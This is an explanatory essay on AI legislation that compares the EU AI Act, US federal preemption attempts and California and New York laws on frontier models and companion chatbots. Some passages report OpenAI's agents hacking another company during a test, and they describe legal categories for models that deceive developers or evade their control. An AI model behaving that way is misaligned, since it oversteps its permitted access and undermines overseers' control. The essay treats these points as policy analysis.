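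Campaigns against data centres have sometimes grown beyond a single site. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents fought a data centre planned by Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta abandoned it in 2022, and the Netherlands then restricted the largest data centres to two locations. The restriction applied to the whole country, but it did not address any other worry about AI. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, after residents defeated a data centre, officials began planning a public park instead. Those residents have what they wanted, and a campaigner for safety testing would have to give them a new reason to stay involved.

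## What happens when one law covers several worries?

A law has to be more exact than a worry. People can worry that chatbots are harming children without deciding which company has to do what, or when. Legislators who cover several worries in one law must decide this for each one, and a rule that suits one worry may do nothing about another. The European Union's AI Act addresses different worries in different parts of the same law. In the United States, politicians have instead tried to block state AI laws on many subjects at once, and people with very different worries have joined together to stop them.

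### From a worry to a rule

A rule about AI needs at least four parts: a harm to prevent, an event that triggers a duty, a party that has the duty, and a remedy if that party fails. In the Air Canada case, the harm was a passenger's lost money, the trigger was a wrong answer from the chatbot on the airline's website, the party was the airline, and the remedy was compensation. If only the chatbot's developer had been liable, the airline would have had less reason to check the answers.

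In *Mapping AI Policy*, a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort these choices into why, how and where. "Why" is the harm, and they list six: disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. "How" covers seven design questions, such as whether to prevent a harm or compensate for it, and whether anyone can enforce the rule. "Where" is the party the rule applies to, which can be anyone from the chip maker to the chatbot user.

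Curl and Rozenshtein's list doesn't match the four worries exactly. Psychological harm corresponds to the conversation worries, and security threats include weapons, but AI escaping human control has no category of its own. They also leave out environmental harm, the main complaint against data centres, because they deal with harms from using AI, not from building it.

The kind of harm limits which remedies can work. A court can correct a wrong fare afterwards by ordering a refund. Nobody could pay compensation for a pandemic that killed millions, and a company facing such a claim would go bankrupt, so rules against catastrophe have to prevent the harm. But such rules require legislators to predict how a general-purpose technology will go wrong, and they may restrict many harmless uses.

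It also matters which party a law regulates. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules become blunter the earlier in the supply chain they apply. A limit on chips affects a cancer researcher as much as someone designing a weapon, whereas a rule for hiring software affects only hiring software. The narrower rule is harder to enforce, though, because there are far more employers than chip makers. Lawyers often recommend giving a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but it can be hard to tell who that is. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, its developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added a warning, and the user could have asked a doctor.

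### Three triggers and two products

Suppose a start-up sells a companion app that runs on a small, freely available model, and a large AI company has a frontier model that only its own staff use, to write code and run experiments. A legislature worried about both could choose among three triggers for its law: the computing power used in training, use in important decisions about people, or conversation with minors.

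Developers can estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. If the app's model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took about 7 × 10²³ operations. A frontier model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the first figure and a twelfth of the second.

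| Trigger | Companion app | Internal frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Not covered | Covered |
| Important decisions about people | Not covered | Not covered |
| Conversation with minors | Covered | Not covered |

The computing trigger doesn't cover the app, however much it harms a lonely teenager. The other two triggers don't cover the internal model, even if it is dangerous, because it doesn't decide on loans or talk to children. The decision trigger doesn't cover the app either, but it would cover a hiring program that the other two triggers don't.

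Lowering the computing threshold to 10²³ would cover the app's model, but the weapons tests that usually come with such a threshold wouldn't help the teenager. The model's developer would have to run them, while the start-up that wrote the character's personality and decided how to keep users talking would still have no duty. The same would be true if the start-up rented a frontier model.

A legislature could instead put all three triggers in one law and attach a different duty to each. This would in effect be three laws under one title, and it could work well. But if one duty applied to all three triggers, the start-up would have to test a flirtatious chatbot for knowledge of viruses, or the frontier developer would have to check the ages of its own engineers.

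Each trigger is also only a stand-in for the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that computing power becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. If a new method cut the necessary computation to a tenth, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take 5 × 10²⁴ and drop below the EU's threshold with its abilities unchanged. For this reason, the EU lets its executive, the European Commission, adjust the threshold. A trigger based on minors has a different weakness, because the company has to find out who is a minor, perhaps by asking every adult for identification.

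Many laws apply only to products on the market. This makes sense for a companion app, which can't harm customers until it is released, but less sense for a frontier model, which can cause harm before then. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked another company during a test.

### How the EU AI Act separates worries

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a separate trigger for each of several groups of worries. Its parts, often described as tiers of risk, also differ in the kind of harm they address. In the Act's terms, a "provider" develops an AI system or has it developed, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses one.

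| Tier | Trigger | Main duties | Nearest worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Specific uses, such as scoring citizens' behaviour or harmful manipulation | Don't sell or use the system | Power, and the worst conversation harms |
| High-risk systems | Use in areas such as hiring, credit, schools and policing, or as a safety part in a product | Manage risks, keep records, test accuracy, provide human oversight | Reliability |
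| Transparency | Talking to people, or making synthetic content | Tell users they are dealing with AI, and mark the content | Deception |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the Commission | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure it against theft | Catastrophe |

The Act does little for people whose main worry is unemployment. It may make some jobs more bearable, because it classes software that assigns tasks or monitors performance as high-risk, and employers have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. But none of the Act's risk tiers stops an employer from replacing a translator with a program that works well.

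Companion chatbots also face few requirements. Most only have to tell users that they are AI, which many users already know. The ban on manipulation is stronger, but it applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A family would find that hard to prove, for the same reasons that causation is difficult to prove in the American lawsuits.

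The Act's top tier for general-purpose models covers those with "systemic risk". The term can include harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it could cover nearly every worry about AI. A code of practice published in 2025, which developers can use to comply, made this more manageable by naming four risks for all of them to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

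It is less clear whether the Act covers the model that never leaves its developer. Most of the Act's duties depend on a company placing something on the EU market. The preamble exempts some models used only internally, but states that the most powerful ones should always be covered. A developer could still argue that a model it offers to nobody falls outside the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus did

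In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, because technical standards were late and so was the setting up of national bodies to check compliance. The resulting law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

| Rules | Old start date | New start date |
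|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on nudification and child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The delay also means that some systems may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 will have to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

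The ban, by contrast, is quick and precise. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A general image generator therefore stays legal if it has good filters but not if it has none, even when its maker never advertised it for nudification.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026. Some governments disliked combining the ban with the delay. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Finland objected that new prohibitions could slow the law down when companies needed to know before August whether the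 delay would happen. Belgium supported the ban's aim but didn't want it to hold up the rest of the law. Ireland supported including the ban if it was carefully drafted.

These comments are good evidence that governments knew they were combining two subjects. The ban didn't obviously make up for the delay, since it did nothing for a job applicant worried about a biased program, but it made the law easier to present. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through Parliament, announced the ban "alongside simplification measures", as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports.

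The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the final vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. More than a quarter of the members who took part abstained. Some of them may have wanted the ban without the delay, or the delay without the ban, but we can't tell how many because a single vote covered both.

Combining the two subjects did speed up the ban. It took effect on December 2, about nine months after the Council's first version (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). The AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to law. A separate ban would normally have needed its own proposal from the Commission and would have lacked the August deadline that sped up the work.

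The law also disappointed some people who wanted lighter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only postpone its requirements. If that is right, companies will face much the same duties in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026.

The separate tiers at least limited the harm from the delay, because legislators could postpone the rules on hiring software without postponing those on frontier models, which had applied since August 2025. If the law had set the same duties for all AI, a delay meant for one worry would have applied to the others too.

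### Blocking state laws all at once

Preemption is when federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. It became the main dispute over AI legislation in the United States because Congress had passed no general AI law and the states had passed many. Curl and Rozenshtein report that state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI.

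| Date | Attempt | Scope and exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the House budget bill | Nearly all state AI rules, with no specific exception for child safety | Passed the House |
| June 2025 | Compromise in the Senate | Five years, with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses | Collapsed within days |
| July 2025 | Senate vote on removing the moratorium | | Removed, 99 to 1 |
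| December 2025 | Proposal to add preemption to the defence bill | | Left out |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order | Challenges to state laws, and a request for a federal law that would spare child safety | In force, but disputed |
| June 2026 | Draft bill in the House | Three years, for laws on AI development | Not passed |

The Senate compromise shows why exceptions are hard to write. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected to the moratorium partly because her state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, agreed with Blackburn on a shorter moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company subject to a state law on companion chatbots could have argued that checking every user's age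 was such a burden. Child-safety groups protested, Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and the Senate removed the moratorium hours later.

In his order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. He also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres, and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the future federal law, so the order didn't bar the Justice Department from challenging a child-safety law in the meantime.

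An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, but Congress has to pass that law or authorize an agency to make the rule. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal move to override state AI laws since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order had singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and by October 2026 there was a court fight over Colorado's rules (Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

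The House draft of June 2026, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered more in return for a three-year block on state laws about AI development. It required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It also extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

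Limiting preemption to "development" could leave states free to regulate what products do. But the line is hard to draw. If a state requires chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users, a company may have to train its model differently, and could argue that the state is regulating development.

By early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a federal standard. Democrats had won both chambers in the November midterms and were due to take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep varying under the new Congress, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

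### Whether bundling united the opponents

A proposal to block every state AI law gives anyone who supports even one of those laws a reason to oppose it. Suppose 30% of legislators refuse to give up state laws on children and chatbots, 25% refuse to give up those on artists' voices, and 20% those on biased hiring. If these views are unrelated, the share willing to give up all three is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 42%. A single bill blocking all three kinds of law would therefore fail, even though a separate bill for each would pass easily.

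The opposition to the 2025 moratorium fits this pattern. Child-safety groups, musicians, unions, consumer advocates and people worried about catastrophe opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Cruz and Blackburn evidently thought the mixture mattered, since their compromise tried to win over two of these groups by exempting the laws those groups cared about.

But the Senate was less united than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz and other senators who had supported the moratorium voted to remove it once the deal had failed. By then it was the middle of the night, and they had little to gain from defending a measure that was going to lose. Many governors may also have objected to the federal government overriding the states on any subject, whatever they thought about AI.

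Unions and consumer advocates were also among the critics of the 2026 draft, according to Tech Times, which reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours even though one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stronger audits could have satisfied that group but would have done nothing for a union that wanted to keep state labour laws.

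So bundling probably united opponents with different worries, but nobody can say how many votes it changed. A better test would be to ask legislators about preempting each kind of law separately, and then all of them together.

### What counts as AI

A law about AI has to define the term, which critics argue is too vague for legislation. Williams and Winters (2025), in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, point out that people use it for chatbots, hiring software, licence-plate readers, rental pricing and spam filters. They prefer "automated systems" as the general term and want each law to name the technology, setting or harm it covers. They argue that calling everything AI makes each modest bill look like a vote on technological progress, so a legislator who wants to stop chatbots from posing as therapists has to respond to claims about AI curing cancer.

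Williams and Winters work for EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, which campaign for more regulation, and they don't measure how often legislators are misled in this way. But their advice to be specific is sound and would be just as useful to people who want fewer rules.

A narrow definition can leave out systems that do the same harm as those it covers. The EU AI Act covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. An employer whose hiring program had learned to reject women could replace it with a points system, written by a manager, that did the same. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but the AI Act wouldn't.

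How much a vague definition matters depends on what the law does with it. A spam filter may well count as AI under the EU Act, but this hardly matters, because the Act's duties depend mostly on a system's tier, and spam filters belong to no tier with significant duties. In a preemption law, the definition almost entirely determines which state rules are blocked, since a rule loses its force as soon as its subject counts as AI. The 2025 moratorium also covered "automated decision systems", which it defined broadly enough to include scores based on ordinary data analysis. It could have blocked a state rule on tenant screening even if no legislator had thought of the software as AI.

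### When a broad law helps

Bundling can also create a majority where none existed. Imagine a chamber of 99 members in three equal groups. One group badly wants protection for workers, another wants limits on companion chatbots just as much, and the third feels the same about tests of frontier models. Each group mildly dislikes the other two proposals. If the chamber votes on each proposal separately, each loses 66 to 33. If one bill contains all three, it may pass unanimously, because each group accepts two proposals it mildly dislikes to get the one it badly wants. The House draft contained a similar bargain, with audits for people who feared advanced AI and a break from state laws for companies.

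A broad law may also leave fewer gaps. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of shops that use AI to charge different customers different prices. This can invade privacy, raise costs and discriminate by race. If three narrow laws covered these harms separately, each regulator might expect another to deal with a complaint. A general duty to assess risks might catch the problem, and could also cover harms nobody has thought of yet.

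A single regulator can also save effort. A company that builds both a model and the chatbot running on it would explain its system only once, and the regulator might notice that the same fault causes flattery in one product and bad medical advice in another. But a specialist in biological weapons isn't necessarily good at detecting discrimination, so the agency would still need separate teams, and it could neglect the smaller teams. If 80 of its 100 inspectors worked on frontier models, few would be left to check companion apps, even though the law covered them.

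The bargain can also fail. The House draft tied audits that might have reassured people about catastrophe to the preemption of state laws. Many Democrats wouldn't accept preemption, so supporters of the audits got nothing. A separate audit bill might have failed too, since some Republicans may have accepted audits only in exchange for preemption.

The strongest argument for a broad law is therefore that it is easier to pass, while the best case for narrow rules is that they work better afterwards. A legislature can get some of both advantages by passing one law with separate triggers and duties, as the EU did. Legislators should also specify what happens to the other parts of the law if a court strikes one down or a later government delays it.

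### Conflation or lobbying

People who understand how the worries differ may still want to combine them, so confusion doesn't explain every bad AI law. An AI company that doesn't want to follow 50 sets of rules gains from blocking all of them, whether they cover deepfakes or biased loans. The moratorium's supporters openly argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. That argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on confusing one worry with another.

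The number of state bills is a better example of conflation. The White House defended the executive order by citing more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, only about one bill in eight became law in 2025, and many AI laws don't apply to developers. Some restrict police use of facial recognition, and others require politicians to label fake videos. Counting all the bills together makes it look as though a developer has to keep track of far more rules than it really does. Lobbyists may know the figure is misleading, but it can persuade only legislators who don't ask what the bills are about.

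Curl and Rozenshtein also suggest that press coverage could lead legislators elsewhere to think one AI law is enough, since the press described both Colorado's law on biased decisions and California's on catastrophic risk as landmark AI legislation. This is plausible, but they don't name a legislature that made this mistake.

The EU's postponement of its rules on hiring and credit is weak evidence that the AI Act covered too many worries at once. Colorado's law dealt mainly with one worry, discrimination by automated systems, and its legislature still postponed it from February to June 2026. In both places, companies complained about the cost of complying and officials weren't ready. A narrower EU law would probably have met the same resistance.

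Researchers could measure the effect of the label more directly. They could ask half of a group of legislators whether Congress should block "state AI laws", and ask the other half about the same laws described by what they do, such as limiting chatbots for children or banning fake nude images. If support for preemption were much lower in the second half, the label would be helping lobbyists win support for it. Similar support in both halves would mean that the legislators already knew what kinds of laws the label covered.

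## What happens when each worry gets its own law?

California has passed or rejected several AI bills that each dealt with one worry. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from AI. In autumn 2025 he signed another bill on the same subject, SB 53, and two weeks later one on companion chatbots, SB 243. The later bills' much lighter requirements for companies explain their success better than their focus on a single worry, because SB 1047 had that focus too.

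### What SB 1047 would have done

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid mass casualties or property damage above $500 million. They would have needed outside testing and a way to shut their models down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general would have received developers' safety plans and could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

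The bill addressed worries about catastrophe and hardly touched the others. If a chatbot had encouraged one teenager to harm himself, the harm would have fallen far below the bill's threshold for severe harm, however large the chatbot's underlying model was.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill, quotes several academic critics, including the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who wanted a bill that was "narrower in scope" and dealt with "specific near-term harms". But SB 1047 already covered a narrow set of harms, and narrowing it further would not have made it address near-term ones.

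Andrew Ng, an entrepreneur, argued that the bill wrongly regulated the technology instead of its applications. This argument is strong for hiring software, because the employer using it can check how it treats applicants. It is weaker when a developer loses control of a model that only it runs, because there is no separate application to regulate. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would cripple academic research, which relies on models that companies share openly. Her objection didn't depend on the type of harm.

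### What the veto message objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These are good questions about reliability, but they matter less for a model that could help build a weapon, because the same model may suggest recipes to one user and tell another how to grow a virus.

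Newsom also mentioned signing more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. One of them, SB 1120, requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, so that software can't make it alone. California law therefore covered such decisions even though SB 1047 didn't.

Other parts of the veto message did judge the bill by its own aim. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. If so, the bill could give people "a false sense of security". This is a fair criticism of a threshold based on computing power. A model trained only on biology could be better at designing a virus than a much larger model trained on everything. But fixing this would mean covering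 more models, which conflicts with the complaint that the bill was already too burdensome.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered Newsom's veto message line by line. He wrote that the safeguards the bill required were mostly to have a safety policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. A year later, Newsom signed a law that required large developers to do much the same.

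### How SB 53 differs

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, what California should do instead. Their final report emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Wiener to add similar measures to SB 53. Newsom signed that bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

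| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ operations to train |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn the model off | No requirement |
| Outside testing | Required | Developers describe how they use it |
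| Penalties | Attorney general could sue, including over harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

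Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They have to publish a framework explaining how they look for dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft and decide whether to release them. But the law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own promises, those that promise less can comply more easily. Publication partly offsets this, because customers, journalists and employees can compare companies' frameworks. A company that weakens its framework also has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

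California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act in covering models that developers never release. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and might not include OpenAI's agents hacking another company in the summer of 2026. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So a law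 written for the people most worried about such break-ins might not require developers to report one that hurt nobody.

The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Smaller developers of frontier models have some reporting duties too, but the law's fines don't apply to them.

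An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as SB 53's sponsors. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead, and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill.

### What SB 243 requires

California's companion-chatbot law covers products based on what they do, regardless of computing power or revenue. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, some video-game characters, and simple voice assistants. A start-up whose companion app runs on a small model therefore has duties under SB 243 but none under SB 53.

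Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They must also tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if safeguards improved or if more suicidal people used the product.

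Users get extra protection if the operator knows they are minors. The chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to prevent it from producing sexual images or telling them to have sex. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night may never see a reminder. Operators have fewer duties towards users whose age they don't know. Fewer users should fall into this group from 2027, when another Californian law, summarised in an analysis by the California State Senate, will require app developers to request a signal of each user's age.

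Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 5,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $5 million. SB 243 could therefore cost a company more than SB 53, under which only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

Megan Garcia campaigned for SB 243, but Common Sense Media and some other child-safety groups withdrew their support after late amendments. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required independent audits and public summaries of their results, but the final law requires neither.

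Common Sense Media preferred AB 1064, a bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that weren't demonstrably safe. Newsom vetoed it the day he signed SB 243, arguing that it was so broad it could unintentionally ban minors from using such products altogether.

Some harms fall outside both new laws. Stein-Erik Soelberg's family says ChatGPT fed the delusions that led him to kill his mother. One killing is far below SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. SB 243 requires protocols for suicide and self-harm, but not for an adult who believes his mother is plotting against him. Transformer quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who worries that a patchwork of laws aimed at different risks will leave gaps like this.

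### New York and Congress

New York's companion-chatbot law took effect in November 2025. Operators must look for signs that a user is suicidal and refer them to a crisis service. They must also tell users of every age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that doesn't comply.

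These rules address one worry, but legislators passed them in a budget bill that also dealt with automatic renewals, "buy now, pay later" loans and prices set by algorithms, according to the bill's text from the New York State Senate.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, became much weaker between its introduction and its final form. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill in June 2025. The bill they passed still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul said the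 bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced most of the bill with rules close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because the rules companies face would vary less from state to state.

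The RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes, however, that the public won't be able to see the reports. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator can also write further rules. It opened registration in November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

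In Congress, the GUARD Act goes further than either state's chatbot law by banning AI companions for minors. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. Roll Call reports that an amendment limited the age checks to companion chatbots and softened the criminal penalties. These changes make the bill easier for adults to accept, but a teenager can also confide in a general chatbot, as Adam Raine did. Even after the vote, civil liberties and privacy groups objected that the bill's language was too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

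A different committee approved a package of online child-safety bills in August 2026. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. The House had passed its own version in June without the Senate's requirement that technology companies take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, so the committee's approval didn't guarantee a law.

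### Which worries have produced laws

Companies in both California and New York have to comply with laws on catastrophic AI risks and laws on conversations with AI. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). Laws on AI and jobs are harder to find and narrower.

| Bill | Nearest worry | Central requirement | Status in December 2026 |
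|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Reasonable care, outside testing | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Similar to SB 53, plus registration | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1064 | Conversation | Keep children from unsafe companions | Vetoed, October 2025 |
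| California SB 243 | Conversation | Suicide protocol, reminders for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York companion law | Conversation | Crisis referrals, reminders for everyone | In force since November 2025 |
| Federal GUARD Act | Conversation | Ban companions for minors | Approved in committee, not law |
| California SB 1120 | Reliability | Qualified human decides on medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |
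| California AB 2602 | Jobs | Limits on contracts for digital replicas | In force since January 2025 |
| California SB 7 | Jobs | Human review before software fires or disciplines anyone | Vetoed, October 2025 |

AB 2602 addresses one of the issues in the 2023 actors' strike. Under it, a studio can't enforce a contract clause that lets it use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, unless the contract describes the uses reasonably clearly or the performer had a lawyer or union to negotiate it. The law protects actors from unknowingly signing away their likeness.

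SB 7, a broader bill, would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers, and required them to tell workers when they used such systems. Newsom vetoed it because he thought its notice requirements were unfocused and would cover harmless tools. Even if he had signed it, an employer could have dismissed a whole department because AI did the work more cheaply, as long as a person made the decision.

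A bill addressing fears about state power also failed that year. Newsom vetoed SB 274, which would have set a default 60-day limit on how long public bodies could keep data from licence-plate readers (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2025).

For job losses, the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Legislative Guide* suggests tax breaks for companies that keep and train their workers, publicly funded apprenticeships, and benefits for people who lose their jobs. These measures cost public money, whereas a state can require a chatbot company to show a crisis hotline at almost no cost to itself. That may be one reason legislators have passed fewer laws about jobs than about chatbots, even though more Americans worry about jobs. Another may be that legislators can tell a company not to encourage suicide without opposing AI itself, but stopping a company from replacing its staff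 means giving up some of the savings that make AI attractive.

### Whether separation explains the results

Nearly every bill in the table deals with a single worry, including those that failed. Dealing with one worry was not enough to get SB 1047, AB 1064 or SB 7 signed. All three would have required more of companies than the bills that became law. California's governor rejected a demanding bill on catastrophe and signed a lighter one, then did the same on chatbots. New York's governor signed a bill on catastrophe only after legislators agreed to make it lighter.

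This is good evidence that weaker duties matter, but it comes from a handful of bills and two governors. Newsom might have vetoed SB 7 because of labour politics unrelated to AI. The GUARD Act is a partial exception, since it won every vote in committee despite its severe ban on companions. A committee vote is easier to win than a signature, though, because members can support a bill while expecting others to change it.

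The industry's softer position on SB 53 was probably in part a result of the bill's weaker duties, not a separate cause of its passage. Anthropic went from cautious support for SB 1047 to endorsing its successor, SB 53, and OpenAI's resistance was milder. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Companies can more easily accept a law that requires what they already do than one that makes them liable for a disaster.

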